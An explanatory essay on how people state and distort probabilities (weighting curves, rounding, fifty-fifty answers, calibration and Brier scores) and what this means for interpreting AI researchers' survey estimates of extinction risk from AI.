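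If limited precision is the cause, sufficiently rare events should all feel alike. Someone whose range had its lower end at 1% would represent a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance identically. The slope should also depend on the range of probabilities a person is dealing with, because a wider range has to fit into the same limited space. Studies of perception suggest that such adjustments happen. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* describes how a stimulus five times as large as another may seem ten times as large in one setting and only twice as large in another.

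Enke and Graeber (2023) instead explain compression by cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether her answer is right. She hedges by moving her answer toward a default, the one she would give without thinking about the question. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) groups this explanation with theories in which people make the best use they can of noisy internal information.

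A simple version of the idea leads straight to Zhang and Maloney's formula. Suppose a researcher treats her first answer as a noisy reading of the right log odds, with a noise variance of s². Before thinking about the question, she would have expected the right log odds to lie around a default, with a variance of t². If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule tells her to report this weighted average:

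log odds of the report = [t² / (t² + s²)] × her reading + [s² / (t² + s²)] × the default

γ is the weight on her reading, and the default is the crossover. If the two variances are equal, γ is 0.5. As she becomes less sure of her answer, s² rises and γ falls toward 0.

On this account, the slope depends on both the person and the question. The same researcher might have a slope near 1 for questions about next year's benchmark scores and near 0.3 for questions about extinction. This hedging isn't necessarily a mistake. Moving noisy readings toward a sensible default makes them more accurate on average, though it biases the answers when the true value is unusually small or large.

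Random noise can also pull average answers toward the middle, even if nobody hedges. Suppose a researcher believes 1%, but her answer is equally likely to be three percentage points too high or too low. She can't answer −2%, so she answers either 4% or 0%, and her average is 2%. If she believed 50%, the same errors would cancel out. Noise in log odds has a similar effect without any answer reaching the end of the scale. If her stated odds are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, she answers 9.2% or 0.1%, which average 4.6%.

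When many people answer a question about a rare event, noise of this kind raises the mean answer but leaves the median close to the typical belief. Hedging moves the median too. Noise should also make a person's answers vary when she is asked the same question again, whereas hedging alone could produce the same compressed answer every time. Given enough answers, researchers can estimate noise and distortion separately, as *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* does for people's confidence in what they have seen. A survey that asks each respondent only once can't separate them.

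### How the explanations fare against the data

Tong and colleagues tested several of these theories, including their own, on judgements of dots that 86 people made in earlier experiments. In their theory, a stated probability is a best guess that combines a noisy internal signal with expectations about which probabilities are likely to occur.

One group of theories assumes that people are equally precise everywhere on the scale, and that answers are compressed because a guess can't go below 0 or above 100%. These theories predict the largest distortions at the ends. The dot judgements instead fitted only models in which people are more precise near 0 and 100% than in the middle, as the log-odds scale implies. Zhang, Ren and Maloney's model shares that feature, but it didn't explain how much the answers varied from trial to trial, or how people adapted when the experimenters changed the set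 of values so that they clustered around two points. The results favour a combination of limited precision and learned expectations over either one alone, at least for perception.

Tong and colleagues also derive a formula that shows how little the dot experiments reveal about very rare events. If a person codes a probability p in log odds with a small amount of noise, σ, and expects all probabilities equally, her average error is approximately

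2σ² × p × (1 − p) × (1 − 2p)

With σ = 0.5, she would report 10% as 13.6% on average, 1% as about 1.5%, and 0.01% as 0.015%. She overstates rare events by about half, however rare they are. A linear-in-log-odds curve with a crossover of 50% and a slope of 0.84 matches her answer at 10%, but it turns 1% into 2.0% and 0.01% into 0.043%, more than four times the original figure. An experiment with percentages between 10% and 90% could hardly distinguish between the two theories, although they differ by a factor of almost three at 0.01%. Anyone who applies a curve fitted to judgments about dots to estimates of extinction risk is therefore guessing which theory is right.

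### An expert with no frequency to perceive

Of the three explanations, limited precision in perception is the least likely to apply to an AI researcher answering a question about extinction. She has no display of dots to judge and no record of past cases to remember. Participants in the dot experiments saw each display for a fraction of a second, whereas she may have had years to consider her answer. She can also write "0.01%" as easily as "10%", and if she calculated her answer from explicit assumptions, she didn't need to rely on an internal sense of proportion.

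Participants in the causes-of-death study also had no frequencies in front of them, yet they compressed their estimates heavily. This seems to count against the reasoning above, but lack of experience may explain the compression. Lichtenstein and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison with the frequencies of common English words and found a slope of 1.03, which means no compression. For the numbers of people in various occupations, the slope was 0.84. They suggest that people judge words best because they read so many of them every day. The result for words also counts against explaining compression as a simple reluctance to write down very large ratios. Nobody has any experience of human extinction, so if compression increases as experience decreases, it should be severe for this question.

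Hedging toward a default fits the researcher's situation better than a limit on perception does, since AI experts openly doubt their own numbers. How much hedging distorts her answer depends on when she does it. Suppose she first inclined toward 0.5%, reflected that her reasoning could be wrong, and settled on 5%. The hedging is then part of her belief, and 5% is a faithful report of it. Whether the hedging improved her calibration depends on how good the default was. Her report would depart from her belief only if she hedged again after settling on 5%, which would count the same doubts twice.

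Respondents who have never worked out an answer are more likely to fall back on a default number. If cognitive uncertainty causes the compression, people who answer a survey in a few seconds should give more similar probabilities than people who have studied the question for years. A survey team could test this by asking respondents how sure they are of their answers and checking whether the least sure give more similar probabilities. Such clustering would support the explanation but not prove it, since unsure people might also share moderate beliefs.

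The default is uncertain. Someone who sees only two outcomes, extinction or survival, might start from 50%, while someone who regards the idea as science fiction might start from one in a million. A researcher who has read other people's estimates might start from 10%, a figure that often appears in the press and was the median in the December 2024 survey. With a default of 10% and a slope of 0.5, a sceptic who believes 0.01% would report 0.33%, and a pessimist who believes 90% would report 50%. Their survey answers would be much closer together than their beliefs.

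A researcher's estimate is noisy if they would give a different answer next week. Careful thought should reduce this noise, and the noise that remains has fairly little effect on the median answer of a large group. It distorts averages of small probabilities more, because a few answers that are much too high raise the average more than any number of answers that are much too low can reduce it.

A researcher who calculates her estimate can still compress the numbers that go into it. Suppose she thinks extinction would require four steps, each with a 10% chance if the earlier ones happen, so the overall chance is 0.01%. If she compressed each step's chance with a slope of 0.5 and a crossover of 50%, she would enter 25% four times and get 0.39%. If she judged the whole event directly with the same slope and crossover, she would say 1%. The calculation reduces the overstatement from a hundredfold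 to about fortyfold. It would reduce it further if she knew enough about the individual steps to judge them with a slope closer to 1.

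## Round numbers, fifty-fifty answers and verbal confidence

Most survey respondents choose among a dozen or so round numbers, and some write 50 when they have no idea. Zhang and Maloney's formula can't describe these habits, whatever its slope and crossover point, because under it a slightly stronger belief always produces a slightly higher answer.

### Heaps at round numbers

Some of the best data on rounding come from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey that asks older Americans for the percent chance of events in their own lives and in the economy. Respondents can give any whole number from 0 to 100. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, counted their answers from 2002 to 2014. The table groups the answers to four of the questions. (The rest of each row is people who gave no answer.)

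| Event | 50 | 0 or 100 | Other multiples of 10 | Other multiples of 5 | Any other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economic depression within ten years | 23.4% | 14.8% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Stock market up within a year | 33.5% | 9.0% | 38.7% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Losing one's job within a year | 12.9% | 40.5% | 32.1% | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| Medical costs of $8,000 or more within a year | 7.9% | 26.0% | 41.9% | 16.2% | 7.1% |

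About half the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse, so someone who would never say 47% may well say 2%. But small differences near zero are large on the log-odds scale, and the finer rounding doesn't fully make up for this. If a person rounds to the nearest 10 in the middle, an answer of 50% covers beliefs from 45% to 55%, whose odds differ by a factor of 1.5. If she rounds to the nearest 5 near the ends, an answer of 5% covers beliefs from 2.5% to 7.5%, whose odds differ by a factor of 3.2.

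People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less, so AI researchers probably round less than the average participant in this study.

### Treating a rounded answer as an interval

People round to different degrees, so the same 5% can be a precise answer from one person and a rough one from another. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed inferring each person's rounding habit from their answers to other questions and replacing each answer with the interval it could stand for. The habits are stable enough for this to make sense, since about 80% of respondents stayed in the same rounding category or moved to a neighbouring one between survey waves.

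Giustinelli and colleagues refined the method and illustrate it with a respondent who answers four questions about her finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85:

1. Her two answers near the ends, 5 and 85, are multiples of 5 but not of 10. The method assumes that she rounds to the nearest 5 there, or more finely.
2. Her two answers in the middle, 30 and 60, are multiples of 10, so it assumes that she rounds to the nearest 10 there, or more finely.
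3. Her 5 becomes the interval from 2.5 to 7.5, her 30 becomes 25 to 35, her 60 becomes 55 to 65, and her 85 becomes 82.5 to 87.5.

The method makes no assumption about where in the interval her belief lies. It can fail if she rounded one answer more coarsely than the others.

Taking rounded answers at face value can exaggerate differences as well as hide them. In another of their examples, two people who round to the nearest 25 believe 37% and 38%, and report 25% and 50%. Near the low end, two AI researchers who believe 7% and 8% would report 5% and 10% if they rounded to the nearest 5, and a reader would conclude that one was twice as worried as the other.

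Manski and Molinari suggested that people may round to keep communication simple or to convey that they have only a rough idea. Rounding for simplicity makes the answer differ from a more exact belief. When respondents have only a rough idea, there is no exact belief to recover, and Giustinelli and colleagues recommend letting them give a range if they prefer.

### Fifty-fifty as "no idea"

In surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, researchers noticed a "blip", a surplus of answers at 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, report two studies in which the blip vanished when people answered on a scale with explicit response options instead of supplying their own number. A person who truly believed 50% should have given that answer in either format. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people answer 50% to say "fifty-fifty", meaning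 that they have no idea.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (2000) that the blip at 50% is larger among younger and less numerate people, and for one-off events, as Mandel and Irwin report in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021). These findings suggest a smaller blip among AI researchers asked about extinction because they are unusually numerate, but a larger one because extinction is a one-off event.

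A 50% answer can also be a considered forecast. A third of the answers about the stock market were 50%, which is a defensible estimate of the chance that prices will rise. Other 50% answers are rounded from nearby numbers. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, found that people had coarsely rounded most of their 50% answers and many of their answers at other multiples of 10.

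The simplest way to learn whether a stated probability is an estimate or means "I don't know" is to ask the respondent. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each number was a good estimate or they didn't know. A survey of AI researchers could easily add the same question.

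When respondents answer 50% because they have no idea, their answers distort the mean of small probabilities more than the median, as random noise does. If 95 researchers average 10% and another five answer 50% for that reason, the mean rises to 12%.

Real surveys contain enough high answers for this to be a concern. In 2022, 9% of AI researchers gave at least a 50% probability to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from advanced AI, up from 3% in 2016, according to *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) by AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey of AI authors. Those 9% contributed at least 4.5 percentage points to the mean of 14%. But many of them were probably expressing real alarm, because the question asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, and someone with no idea had no obvious reason to put half of it on the worst one. The survey's extinction questions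 are more likely to produce the blip, because they ask for a single probability and list no options.

### One per cent as the smallest possible answer

A respondent who thinks extinction is conceivable but extremely unlikely has few natural answers. Zero would mean it can't happen, and the next whole number is 1. Even if the questionnaire accepts 0.02%, that figure looks calculated, and someone who hasn't done a calculation may not want to give that impression. So she writes 1%, whether she believes the chance is one in 200 or one in a million.

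Katja Grace, who leads the survey, considers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* whether respondents who say 5% might mean something far smaller. She wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent. But someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Grace also asks what higher answers would then mean, and whether 10% would have to mean less than 2%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than the rest, which would be odd if people who thought more about the risk came to see that it was minuscule.

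This is a good defence of the median, which would stay at 5% if every 1% answer were changed to 0.0001%. Grace adds that the mean would hardly change either. If a quarter of respondents say 1% but believe 0.001%, correcting their answers lowers the mean by only a quarter of a percentage point. The same correction would lower an average of log odds much more, for example from the equivalent of 5% to 0.9%. Anyone who averages in log odds, or wants to know how far sceptics and pessimists disagree, therefore needs to know what respondents who say 1% actually believe.

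### How a median jumps from 5% to 10%

AI researchers' answers also cluster at round numbers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% probability, and 37.8% gave them at least 10%. A fifth of the answers were therefore at least 5% but below 10%. People rarely write 6, 7, 8 or 9, so most of those answers were presumably 5%.

The published spread of the extinction answers suggests that they also cluster at other round numbers. When the question had no deadline, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, which fits a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 20%. When it was limited to the next 100 years, the span was 19.9 points, which fits quartiles of 0.1% and 20%. If those are the quartiles, a quarter of the people who answered the 100-year version gave 0.1% or less, so not everyone treats 1% as the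 lowest possible answer.

When answers cluster on a few round numbers, the median usually falls on one of them and can move only by jumping to another. One version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, and 51.4% of the 661 respondents, or about 340 people, answered 10% or more. The median is the 331st answer, counting from the lowest, so if ten people had answered 5% instead of 10%, it would have fallen below 10%, almost certainly to 5%.

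On the other two versions the median was 5%, although at least 41.2% of respondents answered 10% or more. To double the median, at most about 9% of respondents would have had to answer 10% instead of 5%. The median's doubling between the 2023 and 2024 surveys could have happened this way, possibly without anyone changing their mind, because the respondents differ from round to round. Such a shift would have added less than half a percentage point to the mean, which rose by about two points, so some answers elsewhere on the scale must have risen too.

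A median can also stay the same when opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% in both years. Publishing the share at or above 10% alongside the median would reveal both problems.

### What readers make of "unlikely"

Many organisations avoid false precision by using words with official meanings. In NATO's intelligence standard, "highly unlikely" means less than 10%, "unlikely" 10–40%, "even chance" 40–60%, "likely" 60–90% and "highly likely" more than 90%.

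Mandel and Irwin tested how well readers recover these meanings. Their 1,202 participants, recruited online in Canada and the United States, read a fictional intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. One group read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would die (or survive), a second read only the numerical range, and a third read both. Participants then gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst meant, and the lowest and highest values the analyst might have had in mind. The middle column of the table covers participants who had seen the full NATO standard beforehand.

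| Forecast gave | Best estimate within NATO's range | Best estimate of exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 39.9% | 23.3% |
| Word and range | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Range only | 69.2% | 2.6% |

Among people who read only a word, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or close to 50%, partly because of the fifty-fifty blip. A quarter of the people in this group who answered about 50% also gave the same number as both the lowest and the highest possible value, as if they couldn't translate the word into a quantity. Without the fifty-fifty answers, the medians fell within NATO's ranges, but the estimates were still closer to 50% than those of people who read only the range. People who read the word and the range together did no better than those who read the range alone.

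In earlier experiments, which Mandel and Irwin summarise, Budescu and colleagues asked participants what probabilities "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" meant in sentences from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports. One group had no guidance, another could consult the IPCC's table of meanings, and a third saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". The third group's estimates agreed best with the official meanings, and its medians were less compressed toward the middle. Budescu and colleagues later repeated the result with samples from 24 countries. It also held for the US intelligence community's terms in an experiment with 924 people, which Mandel and Irwin re-analysed in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*.

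Official meanings also vary, even within a single questionnaire. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), "unlikely" means 21–40% in a question about an intelligence explosion and 10–40% in one about whether AI systems will be able to explain their decisions. These scales are too coarse for extinction risk, even if every reader knows the definitions. Under NATO's standard, a sceptic who believes the risk is 0.01% and a researcher who believes it is 5% would both have to say "highly unlikely", although their estimates differ by a factor of 500.

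### Low confidence and low probability

Hinton gave a 10% estimate though he had little faith in any estimate. Climate and intelligence assessments separate likelihood, the probability of an event, from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence behind the judgement. Under this system, an estimate like Hinton's could be reported with low confidence, while an analyst with good sources on both governments can have high confidence that a war is unlikely.

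Under the European Food Safety Authority's procedure, experts can show that their evidence is poor by giving a wider range of probabilities. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* says that an expert who can't state a probability directly may choose from a table of nine ranges, and should choose several if one would overstate what she knows. If she finds it difficult to judge, it may help to ask whether she wants all nine, which gives 0–100%, "in effect complete uncertainty". An expert with no idea therefore answers 0–100% rather than a low number or 50%.

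Public discussion of AI risk has no convention for whether "low confidence" describes the evidence or the probability. Suppose a researcher tells a journalist that she has "low confidence" that AI will cause human extinction, meaning that the evidence is poor. She thinks engineers are equally likely to learn or not learn to control advanced systems, and puts the risk at 0.1% if they do and 20% if they don't, so her overall probability is about 10%. A reader who takes "low confidence" to mean 1% understates her estimate tenfold. He also misses a strong reason to fund research into whether control is possible, which is that the answer would move her estimate to 0.1% or 20%.

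The same reader could have made the opposite mistake if the journalist had asked about human survival instead. The researcher could just as truthfully have said that she had low confidence in survival, and the reader would have concluded that she thought extinction likely. She could avoid both errors by stating the probability and the evidence separately, for example, "about 10%, but I could easily end up at 0.1% or 20% once we know whether these systems can be controlled."

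## How calibration studies measure distortion

Calibration studies collect many forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and compare the two. The outcomes are needed to show whether a researcher's probabilities run too high or too low, because careful wording can only clarify what she means by "about 10%".

### A calibration curve from 50 forecasts

Suppose a forecaster answers 50 yes-or-no questions about the coming year and uses only three probabilities: 10%, 40% and 80%. At the end of the year, an analyst builds her calibration curve in three steps:

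1. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability.
2. In each group, divide the number of events that happened by the number of forecasts.
3. Plot these frequencies against the stated probabilities. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% |

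Her curve lies above the diagonal at 10% and below it at 80%, so her forecasts were too extreme. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, describe this pattern, which researchers usually call overconfidence, as the most common finding for general-knowledge questions and forecasts. A forecaster whose curve lies below the diagonal everywhere instead gives probabilities that are too high for both likely and unlikely events.

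Small groups make the curve unreliable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who assigns a 10% probability to each of 20 independent events has a 13% chance of seeing four or more of them happen. The result at 80% is harder to attribute to chance, because the probability that 12 or fewer of 20 such events happen is about 3%.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score applies the quadratic scoring rule's penalty to a whole set of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster above scores 0.228. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

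The score alone doesn't show what went wrong, but it divides exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in each group, weighted by group size. Here it is (20 × 0.1² + 10 × 0² + 20 × 0.2²)/50, or 0.020. Resolution measures how well she separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency of 40%, again weighted by group size, or (20 × 0.2² + 10 × 0² + 20 × 0.2²)/50 = 0.032. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the questions. With 40% of events happening, it is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.240. The total is 0.020 − 0.032 + 0.240 = 0.228.

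If she had known the overall frequency in advance and answered 40% every time, she would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.240. Her actual forecasts improved on that score by only 0.012, because poor calibration cancelled most of the benefit of telling the questions apart.

A perfectly calibrated forecast can therefore be useless. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, adapts an example about two weather forecasters in a town where it rains on half of all days. One says 50% every day. The other says either 0 or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Masnadi-Shirazi also argues that two forecasters with the same information can do no better than be calibrated, so any further improvement requires different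 evidence. Practice at estimating probabilities can't give AI researchers that evidence.

### What the slope means

Analysts can also summarise a calibration curve as a line in log odds:

log odds of the frequency = a + b × log odds of the stated probability

Fitting this equation to outcomes gives an intercept, a, and a slope, b. For perfectly calibrated forecasts, a is 0 and b is 1. If b is below 1, the forecasts were too extreme, because the frequencies are closer together than the forecasts. For the 50 forecasts above, b is about 0.5. If b is above 1, the forecasts were not extreme enough, which is the effect compression would have. The intercept shows whether the forecaster tends to expect too many or too few events. For example, if b is 1 and a is −0.69, events happen at half the odds the forecaster states.

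The slope b is easily confused with the slope γ in Zhang and Maloney's formula, but b is used to predict outcomes from reports, whereas γ is used to predict reports from true values. A γ of 0.5 therefore means compression, while a b of 0.5 means exaggeration. If people made no random errors, b would equal 1/γ, so a person with a γ of 0.5 would have a b of 2. Random errors break that relation, and both slopes can then be below 1 for the same person.

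### Experts with and without feedback

Ariely and colleagues note that forecasters at the US National Weather Service have calibration curves close to the diagonal when they predict rain. These forecasters make the same kind of forecast day after day and soon find out whether they were right.

Physicians get slower and patchier feedback, since a patient who recovers at home may never come back. In a 1981 study, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that physicians greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. A doctor who would rather order an unnecessary X-ray than miss a case may let that preference raise her estimate, so the overestimation need not reflect confusion about probability.

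Political experts often wait years to learn whether a forecast was right, and they can explain it away if it was wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in a long study of such experts, published in 2005, that events they had called impossible happened fairly often and events they had called certain often failed to happen.

Later tournaments showed that people can do much better on political questions. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events for the US intelligence community's research agency. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), the project's best 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, stayed accurate year after year. If luck explained their success, their accuracy would normally have dropped after the year they were selected. Rounding their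 forecasts to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate, so the finer distinctions were informative.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of feedback, because the project also trained its volunteers and put them in teams, and weather forecasters have good physical models. But an AI researcher who estimates the risk of extinction has no feedback on that question and no comparable model, so the calibration of weather forecasters is a poor guide to hers.

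### Hard questions, easy questions and selected questions

Whether people are overconfident or underconfident can depend on how hard the questions are. In experiments where people choose between two answers and state their confidence from 50% to 100%, they tend to be overconfident on sets of questions where they get fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Researchers call this the hard–easy effect.

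Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that most of the hard-easy effect, in which people look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, comes from how researchers measure confidence. Ratings on two-choice questions run from 50% to 100%, so a slip can only make the rating too high for someone who is guessing and too low for someone who knows every answer. Luck adds to the effect. Suppose two people each know enough to get 75% right and each say 75%. If one happens to get 70% and the other 80%, the first looks overconfident and the second underconfident. When Juslin and colleagues corrected data from their own laboratory for both problems, the effect shrank by about two thirds, and what remained was too small to distinguish from zero.

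They also compared 95 sets of questions that experimenters had chosen with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all pairs of countries. Average confidence was 73% for both. People got 64% of the chosen questions right and 72% of the random ones, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points on the chosen questions and by one on the random ones. Experimenters apparently favour questions with surprising answers, where knowledge that is usually reliable misleads people.

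Selection explains only part of the overconfidence. On question sets where people got 65% right, overconfidence was ten points for chosen questions and five for random ones. Harvey (1997) had also concluded that some overconfidence remains after researchers fix the selection problem.

For AI forecasts, the selection problem is hard to fix because no one has a list of all possible questions about AI to sample from at random. Tournament organisers pick questions whose answers seem open and interesting. If AI experts do badly, the calibration curve looks the same whether they have poor judgement or the organisers picked unusually misleading questions.

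### One set of judgments, two opposite biases

Findings of compression and findings of overconfidence seem to contradict each other. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which random error disturbs people's true judgements.

In an invented example, a forecaster judges 300 events. The true chance is 10% for 100 of them, 50% for another 100 and 90% for the rest. She recognises the right level about half the time and otherwise makes random mistakes. The table shows how many events of each kind she puts at each level, and how many of those can be expected to happen.

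| True chance | She states 10% | She states 50% | She states 90% | Her average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% |
| 50% | 30 | 40 | 30 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 30 | 60 | 70% |
| Events that happen | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | |

An analyst who reads along the rows groups events by their true chances. The forecaster's answers average 30% for events with a 10% chance and 70% for events with a 90% chance, so he concludes that she compresses her probabilities. A second analyst reads down the columns, grouping events by her answers. Of the events she put at 10%, 30% happen, and of those she put at 90%, 70% happen, so he concludes that her probabilities are too extreme. Both analysts' arithmetic is correct, but her mistakes produce both patterns without any consistent tendency toward caution or boldness.

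The two readings suggest opposite corrections. Along the rows, events with a true probability of 10% are given a stated probability of 30% on average, which tempts people to lower small stated probabilities. Down the columns, events with a stated probability of 10% happen 30% of the time, so a stated 10% should be raised.

The column comparison shows how often events happen when a researcher gives them a 10% chance. The studies of dots and causes of death made the row comparison, because they started from known frequencies and averaged people's answers. They show how people respond to risks of known size. Even if they accurately describe how an AI expert responds to such risks, they don't establish that her 5% must be too high.

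It is also risky to cite the overconfidence literature to argue that a sceptic's 0.1% must be too low, because measured miscalibration depends on the mix of events. Suppose the forecaster makes the same mistakes about 900 events with a 10% chance and 100 with a 50% chance. She now puts 310 events at 50%, of which 270 really have a 10% chance. Only 47 of the 310 happen, or 15%, so her stated 50% is now far too high, though her judgement hasn't changed. If catastrophes that people seriously worry about are mostly very unlikely, AI experts' estimates could be too high for the same reason. But laboratory studies of calibration can't establish whether that assumption is true.

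Some psychologists reject the idea that overconfidence is just noise. Harvey objects that those who call overconfidence a statistical artefact seem to use the word "overconfidence" for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. Ariely and colleagues take the middle position that random error at least adds to apparent overconfidence, whether or not it causes it. The dispute matters less for using forecasts than for explaining how people think, because if events given a 10% chance happen 30% of the time, the forecasts need the same correction whether noise or bias produced the gap.

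Noise also means that findings about individuals don't carry over to groups. Averaging many people's answers cancels much of their random error. Ariely and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the judges probably relied on the same information. Averaging the estimates of up to 60 judges improved calibration but hardly improved resolution, which is how well the estimates separate true from false statements. When judges have different information, theory predicts that averaging more estimates will keep improving resolution, but the averages will not be extreme enough. Individual AI researchers could therefore be overconfident while the average of their answers is underconfident.

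### Skill with numbers

AI researchers are much better with numbers than most participants in these experiments, which might protect them from some distortions. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* reports a test of this with 213 adults from Uppsala, Sweden. The participants judged whether each of 100 randomly drawn statements about countries was true, such as "France has a larger area than Costa Rica", and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They also took three tests of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers.

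On average, participants were 70% confident and got 67% right. Almost all of this overconfidence came from the less numerate half. More numerate participants also had straighter calibration curves. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability, age, gender and the number of correct answers. How precisely participants could compare quantities of dots made no difference to their calibration, which suggests that learned skill with numbers helps, rather than a sharper innate sense of quantity.

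In half of the cases, participants rated "A and B" as more probable than A or B alone, although a combination can't be more probable than either of its parts. The most numerate participants made this mistake only slightly less often. Experts may make the same mistake about AI risk, where they often judge scenarios that require several things to happen. The experiment also can't show whether numerate people distinguish 1% from 0.01%, since its scale had only six steps and started at 50%.

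### How many forecasts a small probability needs

Calibration is hardest to check for the probabilities that matter most in the debate about extinction. Suppose a forecaster has put n independent events at 1% or less, and none has happened. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

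| Forecasts, with no event | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

It takes about 300 independent forecasts with no events to support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 to support one below 0.1%. Repeated forecasts of the same event don't count separately. The Good Judgment Project's million forecasts covered only about 500 events, so even if all 500 had been rare and none had happened, they would only have supported a rate below 0.6%. Related events also count for less. If 300 questions about AI accidents fall into 30 groups, and all the questions in a group resolve the same way, then seeing no accidents only supports a rate below about 10%.

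A small probability is much easier to discredit when the event happens. Plous recounts in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on the program's twenty-fifth mission, NASA officially put the risk at one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. If that figure had been right, the chance of a failure within 25 missions would have been about 1 in 4,000. Such examples need some caution, because people retell the estimates that failed and forget the tiny estimates for disasters that never happened.

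### Should governments ignore these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They start from a principle of liberal democracy, that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI development because of a 10% risk must therefore be able to justify that estimate.

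Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify an estimate of the risk of extinction by AI. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. The second is to use theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining thousands of observed small impacts with physics, but there is no comparable theory for predicting technology and governance. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, which others could trust if she had a good record. But they argue that skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and that a record can't be used to check whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

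They support the last point with a thought experiment in which one forecaster always states the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead, an evaluator would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Under the Brier score, the evaluator would need on the order of a trillion, and they call such overestimation "simply empirically undetectable".

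Far fewer questions would be needed if both forecasters answered the same ones. Most of the luck would then cancel out, because their scores would differ only on events with a true chance below 1%. About 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern such rare events, so an evaluator who asked only about rare events would need about 1,000 questions. That is still a lot of independent events, but it is feasible in fields with good records, such as insurance or medicine. Applying the results to AI would be harder to justify, because a forecaster might judge rare diseases perfectly and still be very bad at judging the risk from machines that don't exist yet.

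Other writers on existential risk share their doubt about past cases. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far. This would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

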